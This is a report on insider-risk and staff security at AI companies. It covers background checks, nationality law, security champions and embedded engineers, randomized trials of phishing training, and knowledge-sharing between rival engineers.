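A standard commercial background check confirms past jobs and looks for a criminal record. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can't reveal debts that make someone easy to bribe or contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The check may not even establish who the applicant is. North Korean workers have obtained remote IT jobs in the US using stolen identities and AI-generated photos. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the US keeps company laptops running so that the worker appears to be there.

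According to Constantin, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill* describes a theft of data from Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI and Anthropic. The thieves got information that could help someone impersonate those experts, including biometric data used to check identities.

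Monitoring doesn't easily catch an impostor after they are hired. Much of the software that looks for insiders compares people with their own past behavior, which fails for someone who was never honest, as *'A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline'* (Athow and Hale, 2026) explains. The company can instead compare new hires with others in the same job, and keep them away from its most valuable secrets for the first few months. The cheapest defense is to meet each new employee and contractor in person, check their documents, and hand over the laptop and security keys there.

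Vetting at hiring also can't detect someone who becomes a threat later. Linwei Ding had been at Google for about three years before he began copying documents, so even a perfect check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone gets much more sensitive access.

### Clearance-like screening

Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to vet staff more thoroughly. The government could extend security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or investigators could use parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Formal clearances would also let staff see classified warnings, but a company usually needs a government contract to sponsor anyone. Using only parts of the process seems more practical for a company whose staff mostly do unclassified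 work. The paper's experts ranked better vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside their top ten for importance.

That modest ranking seems about right, because deep checks wrongly flag far more people than they catch. Suppose that one new hire in 1,000 intends harm, and that a deep check catches half of these people but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A company that hires 500 people a year would catch one harmful hire every four years and flag 100 honest people in that time. If it checked only the 60 hires in the most sensitive jobs, and harmful hires were five times as common among them, it would flag 20 honest people for each harmful one it caught. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a conversation or a less sensitive project, but not if it leads to automatic rejection. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict screening slows research and puts off talented people. *The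 next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (Kyzer, 2026) raises the same concern about government agencies.

Companies can't use every screening method that government agencies use. Huxiu reports that security chiefs recommend checking candidates' finances and social media, and even giving them polygraphs. US law forbids most private employers to use polygraphs in hiring. The tests are also unreliable: Aldrich Ames passed two at the CIA while spying for Moscow. Disability law also limits questions about mental health, which government investigators are allowed to ask.

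Senior people tend to escape vetting altogether. Huxiu says about 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone compromising an executive. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she worked for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's board reinstated him within two weeks, saying his return posed no security risk. Whatever the truth, a company shouldn't have to learn about such a relationship from the news. Executives should go through the same checks as the researchers they supervise, and a board committee should receive the results.

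### What the law says about nationality

In the US, it is often illegal to keep Chinese citizens, or all foreigners, away from sensitive work, as some executives will be tempted to do. Federal law bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin. This protects people on work visas as well as citizens with foreign parents. A separate law bars most employers from preferring citizens to refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, equality law treats nationality as part of race.

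Export controls complicate hiring because showing certain controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the company may need a license first. But permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt, and companies can't use the rule to justify advertising jobs for citizens only. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from some non-citizens during its export checks.

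A nationality ban would also be poor security. It would exclude many of the best AI researchers, and it would not have stopped Hanssen or Ames, who were both American. A company can instead ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about money from foreign governments, outside jobs and unexplained approaches. Some staff face a particular danger because a foreign state can threaten their relatives who still live there. The company should tell all employees in advance that anyone who reports such a threat will get legal help and keep their job.

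## Placing security engineers and security champions in research and product teams

A company of 1,500 people might have about 43 security staff, too few to sit in on every research meeting. Two common ways to get security work done within teams are security champions, who spend part of their time on their own team's security, and embedded security engineers, who are full-time specialists working inside a product or research team. Without either, teams depend on central reviewers, who check designs and code when someone asks or a launch is near.

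### Why a test and a course changed so little

Many companies start more simply, by paying outsiders to attack a product and report its flaws (a penetration test) and then sending the developers on a course. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, followed one software group for a year as it did both. The group had 37 members in seven small teams across three continents. Consultants attacked its product for two months, reported 56 vulnerabilities (24 of them critical), and ran a three-day workshop for 23 members.

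The group fixed 4% of the vulnerabilities before the workshop and about 77% in the two months after it. Developers enjoyed the course and said they had become much more aware of security. But in interviews six to ten months later, 14 members of the group couldn't point to any specific change in how they worked. One team had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as considering whether a new feature had introduced vulnerabilities. Nobody could name a person responsible for the product's security, and one developer replied, "Good question. All of us [are responsible], or not?"

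Managers ranked work by its expected business value and assumed customers wouldn't notice security. They tracked the number of open vulnerabilities, so developers fixed those, but nobody asked them to do more. A later paper on the same group, *Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017), adds that members admitted they needed to change but defended the structure that prevented it.

The study covered one group without a comparison, and the burst of fixes may have had more to do with the release schedule than the workshop. The group also had no security champion, so the study shows a gap that a champion might fill, but not whether one would have succeeded.

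More recently, 19 experts from 12 companies described similar problems in interviews for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025). They mainly blamed complexity, low awareness and unsuitable processes, all made worse by a shortage of skilled people. One reason to use security champions is to cope with that shortage, since they already work at the company.

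### A champion's week

A champion with four hours a week might spend half an hour in the team's planning meeting, asking what the new work will affect. They might spend another hour or two answering colleagues' questions and reviewing risky changes, an hour on a call with the central team and other champions, and the rest on training or a small fix, such as removing a password from a script. Every few months, the champion brings the team together for threat modeling, an exercise in working out how someone might attack what the team is building.

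Companies differ in how much they ask of security champions. Å Energi, a Norwegian energy company, makes its champions responsible for organizing threat modeling and security testing. Equinor, in *What is a Security Champion*, mostly asks its champions to speak up, come to meetups and share what they learn with their team. Neither company requires security expertise. Equinor's version is easier to keep going, but a team that handles model weights needs someone with specific duties.

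Synopsys, a software company, says that some firms choose one or two security champions for each product group, while others choose them to cover a technology or a region. OWASP SAMM, an open guide to software security, suggests looking for people who already help colleagues in internal forums. There is some evidence against choosing only people who know the rules and follow them.

*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) analyzed 608 employees' answers to questions about realistic dilemmas at a large company and sorted the employees into four types. Hierarchists rely on existing rules and systems, individualists on themselves, and egalitarians on the group, while fatalists think what they do makes little difference. About 63% of people in sales and services were hierarchists, compared with 40% in the whole company. In operations, 55%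 of the people with the most active attitude to security were fatalists. One operations employee explained that teams shared logins because individual ones might not work, so a champion who only repeated the password policy to that team would achieve little.

About 43% of individualists added written comments to their answers, compared with 25% of hierarchists. So the hierarchists, who looked most like ideal champions, were the least likely to tell the security team what was wrong with its rules. Becker and colleagues conclude that a company also needs champions who question policy. This seems right for a research company, but their evidence is fairly thin. Each person answered only three or four questions, so their type may depend on one or two answers, and the survey didn't track how well any champions did. A company could at least ask each candidate which security rule they would change,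 and be wary of anyone who can't think of one.

A champion's manager has to agree to the role before it starts, as DZone advises, so that the champion has protected time for security work. A manager with 20 people, one of whom spends a tenth of their time as a champion, should plan for 19.9 people's work. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (Jaatun and Cruzes, 2021) notes that agile teams often neglect security because nobody makes it a priority or because they can't see why it matters to their project. The paper presents a case study with champions and proposes steps for setting up and maintaining the role.

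**Training and the link to the central team.** New champions could spend two days learning about the company's systems and recent mistakes, then train for about an hour every week or two. Each should have a named contact in the central team who answers questions within a day. Otherwise the champion has to guess, and colleagues will treat the guess as official.

A champion's security work should count toward promotion. The security team should provide a written assessment of that work, because the champion's manager may never see the problems it prevented. Paying champions for each flaw they find would be a mistake, since it encourages them to report trivial ones.

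### An embedded engineer's week

An embedded engineer joins a project when the team starts planning, before anyone has decided where to store its data, then attends the team's daily meetings and spends most of the week writing code with them. Security Magazine observes that security staff usually get involved only before development starts or after it ends. If researchers want an AI agent to search internal documents, the embedded engineer can create a login for it that expires after an hour and opens only the folders it needs. A champion would probably have to ask for help with that, and a central reviewer might not hear about the agent until it was running.

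The best case for embedding security engineers comes from a study that did something similar, *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (2020). Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues placed two PhD students in a software company for a total of 1.5 years of research. The students joined in coding and meetings, attacked the company's software and watched how people reacted to the flaws they found. The researchers found that staff sometimes introduced or overlooked vulnerabilities on purpose, because responsibility was divided among several parties and was hard to manage. Palombo and colleagues' 2019 poster lists reasons for leaving flaws alone, including that fixing everything costs too much and that attackers are unlikely to find bugs that have been there for years. The second reason is weaker now that attackers can use AI models to search for flaws.

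A course can't solve that problem, because the staff already knew about the flaws. Palombo and colleagues recommend that security experts work alongside developers, where they can see these trade-offs and build tools that fit the work. The US National Science Foundation's record for *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* also summarizes a second study, in which a PhD student worked as a software engineer at a company for eight months. The team's security practices improved during that time, and the researchers think this was because developers who cared about security showed colleagues how it applied to their product. These developers were closer to champions than to embedded specialists, so the study supports both arrangements. Neither study had a comparison group, though, and a team may behave better when a security researcher is present.

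An embedded engineer can also go native, which means coming to see risks the way the team does. After a year of shared lunches and missed deadlines, it is hard to tell friends that they can't launch. A few rules make this less likely:

- The engineer reports to the security team, which decides pay and promotion after asking the research lead for comments. Microsoft's deputy CISOs connect security and engineering in a similar way, for whole divisions.
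- Someone else in security approves any exception to the rules that the engineer's own team requests.
- Embedded engineers meet for half a day each week to go through each other's difficult decisions.
- Engineers change teams after about 18 months. If it takes three months to learn a team's work, they spend a sixth of each posting learning. With yearly moves, they would spend a quarter.

### Comparison with a central review team

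| | Central review team | Champions | Embedded engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Specialists' pay, plus the time teams spend waiting | A little of many people's time, plus training | Specialists' pay, usually for a few teams only |
| Speed | Days or weeks if there is a queue | Minutes for simple questions | Minutes or hours, including for difficult ones |
| Knowledge of the work | Limited to what the team submits | Very good, but with less security skill | Good after a few months |
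| Independence | High | Low, since the team's manager sets their pay | Medium, if they report to security |
| Extra people who learn secrets | Everyone who reviews sensitive work | None | One for each team |

The last row matters more at an AI company than at most others. An embedded engineer who moves between three research teams learns the algorithmic secrets of all three, which conflicts with the need-to-know principle. A champion already knows the team's secrets. Embedded engineers in the most sensitive teams should therefore get the same vetting as the researchers, and the company should be reluctant to move them from one closely guarded project to another.

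The main reason to keep some central review is independence, since a champion is badly placed to refuse their own manager's request to copy model weights to a new system. For most other decisions, central reviewers' distance from the work is a handicap. In *Infiltrating Security into Development*, Weir, Migues and colleagues found that security professionals' policing role had shrunk since 2015 at the security-focused companies they studied. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) reports practitioners' advice to put security people into development teams when it is unclear who owns security. This only helps if the company also names an owner, because otherwise the team may assume that the new specialist is responsible.

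### What the industry survey can show

Weir and colleagues used data from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey of how companies secure their software. Assessors interview about 20 people at each company and record which of more than 100 security activities it carries out. Black Duck (2026), the security company that publishes BSIMM, covered 111 organizations with 223,700 developers in the latest edition, BSIMM16. It found a 29% increase in the number of organizations that offer security expertise through open collaboration channels, where developers can get quick answers without booking a review.

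In Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), 80 of 130 firms had security champions, with an average of 93 champions and a median of 40. More than 80% of the highest-scoring firms had champions, compared with 20% or 38% of the lowest-scoring firms (the report gives both figures). According to Cankurt's *Building a Security Champions Program*, firms with active champions programs scored 25% higher overall.

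Champions may not be the reason these firms score higher. Having a champions program counts toward the score, which gives firms with champions a small advantage. Older security programs also tend to have both higher scores and champions. Among firms that BSIMM had assessed more than once, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of those on their first assessment. A company that takes security seriously for ten years will probably do most of the scored activities, and champions may be a result of that rather than a cause. The report admits that it can't tell which is the case.

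The score also measures activities rather than break-ins, and *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) points out that BSIMM marks each activity only as adopted or not. A firm whose champions have stopped meeting could therefore get the same mark as one whose champions are busy every week. Black Duck sells security products and services, and two of the four people who wrote Weir and colleagues' analysis worked for Synopsys, which ran the survey at the time. Outsiders can't check the results because confidentiality agreements cover the data. BSIMM is good evidence that many serious companies use champions, but weak evidence that champions make a company safer.

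### Research code that lasts a week

These studies are about products that developers maintain for years, but an AI researcher may write a script in the morning, run it overnight and never open it again. If 600 researchers each start two new experiments a day, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each experiment, the company needs 25 full-time reviewers, more than half of a security team of 43, mostly to check code that nobody will use the following week.

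It makes more sense to review the few long-lived systems that every experiment uses, such as the program that starts jobs on the computing cluster and the storage that holds the results. An embedded engineer can change the job launcher so that each experiment gets only the data specified for it and its login expires when the experiment ends. Researchers can then change their scripts as often as they like. *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (2025), a case study of a team that automated its security testing, supports this approach to some extent. The developers reported little disruption to their daily work and more confidence in the program's security, though their confidence doesn't show that the program was safer. The paper also recommends assigning dedicated people to such integration work.

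Automation won't catch everything, because the risk in research often comes from a change of plan. A project that started with public data may add customer conversations on Tuesday. A champion doesn't need to read every script, but should ask the team to mention four kinds of change:

- using a new source of data, especially customers' data
- connecting an outside tool or a new AI agent
- copying a checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights, to somewhere new
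- bringing in someone from another team or company

This takes a few minutes in a planning meeting, and a researcher who knows the project will notice a missing answer much sooner than a specialist who visits once a month.

### Sixty champions or six engineers

A company with 1,200 technical staff in 60 teams of 20 would have 60 champions if it placed one in each team. If each champion spent 10% of their time on security, together they would equal six full-time people. Cankurt recommends more champions, one for every 8 to 12 developers, each spending 10% to 20% of their time on security. The same company would then have 100 to 150 champions, equal to between 10 and 30 full-time people. The firms in BSIMM14, including those with no champions, had about one champion for every 36 developers.

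The alternative is to hire six embedded engineers, who would cost about $2.1 million a year at $350,000 each. Champions are already on the payroll, but their time has a cost too, and a researcher's time may well be worth more than an embedded engineer's. The six engineers could also give teams more hours of help. If each champion spends two of their four weekly hours on training and meetings, the 60 champions have 120 hours a week left for their teams. If each embedded engineer spends eight hours of a 40-hour week with the security team, the six have 192 hours left, and they are more skilled at security.

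Embedded security engineers can't cover many teams well. If six engineers split 60 teams between them, each has ten teams and about three hours a week for each one, which makes the engineer more like a visiting consultant. If each engineer joins a single team, the other 54 teams have no security engineer.

A mixture of security engineers and champions is probably best. The six engineers could each take two of the teams that handle weights, training methods or customer data, covering 12 teams and 240 people. The remaining 48 teams would each have a champion. Together, the engineers and champions would provide the equivalent of 10.8 full-time people, or 0.9% of the technical staff's time. The company could start with the champions while it recruits the engineers, but it should have at least one specialist in place first, because new champions will have a lot of questions.

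### How these arrangements fail

Lack of time is the most common problem for security champions. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* warns that vague and growing duties make them lose interest and struggle to keep up with their main jobs. In an AI company, champions will lose their security hours in the weeks before a model launch or a paper deadline, which is also when people take the most shortcuts. If 60 champions are each given four hours a week but lose them in half the weeks of the year, the company gets three full-time equivalents instead of the planned six. The central team should ask champions each month how many hours they had. If they usually had only one hour a week, the company could instead appoint 30 champions with a full day a week each. The planned total is the same, but if each champion spends two hours a week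 in meetings, 180 hours a week are left for the teams rather than 120.

Another danger is that managers blame champions for incidents. If each of 60 teams has a 5% chance of making a serious security mistake in a year, the company should expect about three such mistakes a year. If a manager responds to the first one by asking why the champion didn't catch it, the other champions will notice and, because they are volunteers, will soon stop making time for the role. Before appointing any champions, the company should say in writing that each team's manager is responsible for its security and the champion only advises.

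The central team can also use champions to get rid of its own work. It might close its review queue, announce that security is everyone's job, and tell the board that it has 60 champions. The developer who answered "all of us, or not?" had managers who believed something similar. A champion left with the central team's work may know that a researcher is about to connect an unapproved tool to a channel full of unpublished methods, but have no way to stop it.

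Champions need a little authority of their own. They could be allowed to stop anyone from connecting an outside tool or copying model weights to a new location until someone on the central security team decides. The central team would have to answer within a day, and the CISO would hear about every request that waited longer. If answers regularly take a week, researchers will pressure the champion to stop asking.

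## Training staff: what awareness programs achieve

Champions and embedded engineers work with technical teams, but an attacker can also write to a recruiter, an accountant or a new hire. Most companies try to prepare everyone through awareness training, partly because regulators and insurers expect it. In a standard program, all staff take an online course once a year, usually videos and a quiz. The company also sends them simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the trick and how to spot the next one.

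Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, which would put the average trained person ahead of roughly 85% of untrained people. The estimated improvement in behavior was about a third as large and uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Some of the behavior studies relied on people's own reports of what they did, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*.

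### The UC San Diego Health trial

One of the best tests of the standard program took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed the results for 19,789 employees. In each of eight months in 2023, the center sent every employee one simulated email, drawn from a set of ten. It had randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950 people, which differed only in what people saw after clicking:

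- an error page that didn't mention phishing (the control group)
- a page of general tips
- a general question-and-answer exercise
- a page of tips about the email they had just fallen for
- an exercise about that email

Everyone also had to take a yearly course that covered phishing at length. Because people had joined at different times, some had finished it days before a simulated email and others many months before. The timing made no clear difference, and people who had taken the course in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to repeat it. Nobody was exempt, so this comparison could not detect a benefit that never fades. Such a benefit seems unlikely, since earlier studies found that what people learn from these courses wears off within a few months.

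The lessons after a click helped only a little. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of message affected the click rate far more, as these five examples show.

| Simulated message | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
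| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

One reason for the small effect is that people finished only 24% of the lessons and ended over half of the sessions within ten seconds. They were just as likely to finish a repeat lesson as their first, so boredom with the tests doesn't seem to explain this. The lessons also reached only people who had clicked, about a tenth of staff in a typical round. Many of the others needed the lesson too, since 56% of employees had clicked at least once by the eighth month.

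People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later message than people who received the exercises but never finished one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this isn't quite the same as being 19% less likely to click. If 10% of the people who never finished an exercise would click on a message, about 8.3% of those who finished one would.

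Employees chose whether to finish the exercises, though, and someone who patiently answers every question may be careful with email anyway. Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished the pages of tips had no such advantage, which suggests that the exercises did teach something. I give that argument only moderate weight.

People who complete an exercise may be quite different from those who complete a page of tips, because the exercise takes patience and the page only requires clicking a button at the bottom.

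### Trials at other employers

A longer trial had a worse result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large logistics, transport and finance company for 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary lesson whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email. That half went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the other half. One possible explanation comes from a later questionnaire, in which 43% of the people who remembered the lesson said that seeing it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack.

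In the same trial, warnings on suspicious emails were much more effective. Employees who saw a short warning above a suspicious email clicked 1,427 times, while those who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion worked about as well.

Lessons may work mostly as reminders. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested this by sending three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some of those who fell for an email saw a lesson, while others only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who got lessons and 1.5% of those who got warnings. These percentages represent only ten, one and two people, so their exact sizes mean little, but the lessons had no clear advantage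 over a plain warning. Most of the employees interviewed had closed the lesson without reading it, and the few who read it said they already knew the rules. Compulsory training for people who failed twice made no measurable difference, and neither did rewards for reporting.

In a trial of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company, training had no detectable effect. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that 10.5% of trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff. The title slightly overstates the result, because the company allowed only 462 people in the untrained group. The margin of error on the difference is therefore nearly three percentage points in either direction, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

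The project also shows that early results can mislead. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster based on about 4,000 of the employees, stated that interactive training had increased reporting by 37%. In the full trial, 9.9% of people with interactive training reported the simulated emails, compared with 8.9% of untrained people, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Why an untrained comparison group matters

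The most encouraging recent figure comes from a European group of 20 companies with about 1,300 employees. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports that compulsory lessons there cut successful phishing by 52% within six to eight months. The share of simulated phishing emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% at the end of the year. But everyone got the training, so the study can't show how much the rate would have changed without it.

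Differences between the emails may account for much of the fall. The companies used 31 different messages during the year, with success rates from 0% to 36%. Based on the San Diego control group, a company that sent the vacation message in January and the Outlook message in December would see clicks fall by 95% even if its employees learned nothing. Holidays also matter, as the lowest rate in the European study was in August, when many employees were away.

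Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another, and attribute this to the immediate feedback. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. If everyone got ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of falling for each (the study's average), and never learned, about 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those people would fall for exactly one.

A company with no untrained group can try to correct for such problems with statistics. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, which covers 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. After clicking on one email and seeing the lesson, 20% of people clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap arose because some people are more prone to clicking. After adjusting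 for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click. It also depends on the adjustments being right. The results on lesson design are more useful. The increase almost disappeared when the lesson combined an appeal to emotion or a simple rule of thumb with a clear request to report suspicious emails. There were only 17 lessons, so something else about those emails could be responsible, but a request to report is easy to add.

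### One click can be enough

If 10% of a company's 1,500 employees would click on a phishing message, an attacker who writes to all of them gets 150 clicks. If training lowers that rate by two percentage points, the attacker still gets 120. The attacker needs only one person to hand over a useful login, so the company is hardly any safer.

Training helps somewhat more when the attacker writes to only a few people. With ten targets, it lowers the chance of at least one click from 65% to 57%. That reduction is worth having if the training is cheap, but training is a poor substitute for hardware security keys. It also does nothing to stop attacks that don't involve tricking anyone. According to Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), about 31% of the breaches that Verizon analyzed began with a software flaw, the most common way in.

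A falling click rate may also mean only that the test emails have become easier to spot. In the financial technology trial, 7% of people clicked on easy messages and 15% on hard ones, as rated by the NIST Phish Scale, a US government method for judging how difficult a phishing email is to detect. A security team with a target click rate of 2% can therefore meet it by sending easier emails.

### Why reporting speed may matter more

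Once one employee reports a phishing email, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox, block the fake site and check who has already visited it. In the example above, training prevents 30 of the 150 clicks. Deleting the email prevents more clicks than training does if over a fifth of the people who would have clicked haven't opened it yet.

Staff can report quickly enough for this to work. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 20% within 15 minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 people, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. This is a bit optimistic, because the chance of at least one report that early is 57% with eight reports (1 − 0.9^8) and 93% with 25. The chance of at least one within 15 minutes is 83% even with eight reports.

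Fast reporting won't always prevent the first click. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated emails that people had both clicked on and reported, and the first report came before the first click for only nine of them. For the other eight, a fast report would still have limited the damage if someone on the security team was ready to act on it.

Attacks on a handful of people are harder to catch this way. If an attacker emails five researchers and each has a 10% chance of reporting the message, the chance that at least one does is 41%. That chance rises to 71% if each researcher reports at the 22% rate found among frequent computer users in the 15-month trial. An AI company therefore has good reason to raise its reporting rate, particularly in the teams that handle model weights and unpublished methods.

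It is less clear that training raises the reporting rate. DomainTools reads Verizon's 2025 breach report as a sign that teaching people to report has helped, but the randomized trial at the financial technology company found no significant effect, and the San Diego trial didn't measure reporting. Making it easy to report and replying to reports seem more promising. The company in the 15-month trial added a report button to its email program, and staff used it at a steady rate throughout. People who were told they had correctly spotted a bad email later reported more, although they may already have been keener. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for people to check across more than 21,000 users. People who have already clicked also need to report, but they are unlikely to if they expect punishment.

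### New hires

In the European study, new employees were less than 10% of staff during hiring periods but made about 25% of the clicks on phishing emails. They were at least three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for one, which should worry any fast-growing company.

Tóth and colleagues don't define how long someone counted as new, so this estimate assumes three months. If a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people in a year at a steady percentage rate, as OpenAI roughly did, about 24% of its staff at any time have joined in the past three months. If these new staff are three times as likely to click as everyone else, they account for nearly half of all clicks.

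More instruction on the first day probably won't fix this. New hires in the study had to take a course and answer at least eight of ten questions correctly before they could use internal systems, so they had already shown that they knew the rules, but they didn't yet know what was normal at the company. In the first week of a job, most emails from strangers about tax forms, benefits and new accounts are real, and a new employee doesn't know that the finance team never asks for passwords or that the head of research doesn't text urgent requests.

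A company can make the first weeks less confusing by giving each new hire a short list of the messages to expect, with the tools and senders involved. It could put all genuine setup tasks on one internal page so that nobody has to follow a link in an email. A named colleague could answer questions like "is this really from payroll?" within minutes, and each new hire could practice reporting a harmless test message on the first day. None of the trials tested these measures, but they are cheap and address the likely cause.

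### What training can still do at an AI company

A company probably can't drop the yearly course, but it can shorten it. If 1,500 people each spend an hour on it, the course takes about 0.8 of one person's working year in total. Cutting it to 15 minutes leaves 45 minutes per person for training that fits their job.

Few researchers have studied training designed for particular jobs. Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, searched more than 1,200 papers and found 29 relevant ones, of which only five mentioned adapting training to a role or department. They then interviewed 16 people and surveyed 93 at nine organizations. Human resources staff described messages from people posing as executives and job applications that contained malware, while accountants worried more about fake invoices. Both groups wanted shorter sessions based on realistic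 situations. The study recorded preferences, however, and people may enjoy a format that doesn't change their behavior.

Researchers at an AI company get plenty of genuine messages from recruiters, investors and conference organizers, so telling them to distrust strangers is useless. In the European study, 4.6% of people fell for a fake job invitation from Google, slightly below the average for all the emails. But a spy posing as a recruiter can get secrets without a malicious link, by asking a candidate weeks later to explain in detail how they made a training run cheaper. A 20-minute briefing could go through a realistic approach from the first message to that question, and tell researchers whom to contact if something feels odd. It should also assure them that the company won't consider them disloyal for talking to a recruiter, because otherwise they are unlikely to mention it.

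**Voice and video impersonation.** Attackers fooled Twitter staff over the phone in 2020, and attackers can now imitate a colleague's voice or face. According to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the median click rate in phishing simulations was 2% by phone or text message and 1.4% by email. This is weak evidence that phones are more dangerous, because the gap is small, Keepnet sells such simulations, and Verizon had trouble finding companies that test voice calls.

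Companies should not rely on teaching staff to spot fakes. An expert quoted by IEEE Transmitter (2025) thinks that even security-aware people can no longer reliably recognize emails written by AI, and there is little reason to expect fake voices to be easier. Staff should instead end any call in which someone asks for access, money or secret information, and call the person back on the number in the company directory. This works however good the imitation is. Staff will follow the rule only if senior people accept being hung up on, so the chief executive should publicly thank the first employee who does it to them.

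A company could rehearse its response to an attack by staging an incident in which a researcher reports, on a Friday evening, having typed a password into a suspicious web page. The security team must cut off the account, find out what it gave access to and decide whom to call. The company times each step, fixes whatever took longest, and repeats the exercise a few months later with a different problem, such as a caller who persuades the help desk to replace a security key. Rehearsals can expose failures like Twitter's in 2020, when some employees reported the suspicious calls but the attack still succeeded.

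The phishing trials tested none of these three kinds of training, so the case for them rests mostly on how the attacks work. A company could test some of them itself. It would struggle to detect a two-point drop in clicks with a single email, because that takes about 3,200 people in each group. But a callback rule ought to have a much larger effect. If 30% of untrained people would comply with a caller's request and the rule halved that share, about 120 people in each group would be enough. The company could brief a random half of 240 employees first, have its red team phone all of them a month later, and then brief the rest.

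## Changing how staff share information at work and socially

An engineer's friend from graduate school who now works at a rival company might ask why a training run keeps failing. Engineers answer questions like that all the time, often for good reasons. A rule about hanging up and calling back, which helps employees who get strange phone calls, doesn't help in this situation.

### Why engineers help their rivals

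American steel engineers were doing the same in the 1980s, as von Hippel found in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), a chapter based on his 1987 study. He interviewed managers at 11 minimills, which make steel from scrap. Managers at the four largest firms and at six chosen at random all said their firms traded private know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms trained a rival's workers for free. Von Hippel added the eleventh firm, Quanex, which allowed no plant visits, because other managers told him it was unusual. He couldn't check what the managers said, but they gave very similar accounts.

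Engineers traded information informally. An engineer with a problem called someone they had met at a conference. That person helped unless the answer seemed vital to their own firm, and expected a favor later. An engineer who never helped in return would presumably have stopped getting answers.

Von Hippel explains this with a simple model. R is what a piece of know-how is worth to a firm when a rival also has it, and ΔR is the extra value of keeping it from that rival. Suppose two firms each have one such piece. If both share, each ends up with 2R. If neither does, each has R + ΔR. In the long run, both firms therefore do better by sharing when R is greater than ΔR. If R is $1 million and ΔR is $200,000, each firm gets $2 million by sharing and $1.2 million by not sharing. If ΔR is $5 million instead, each firm gets $6 million by not sharing.

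Most know-how has a low ΔR because a competent rival could work it out in a few weeks. But its value can change. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's team that they stopped sharing relevant know-how before a big government contract and started again once someone had won it. People can also misjudge the value. One steel firm earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a certain shape, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

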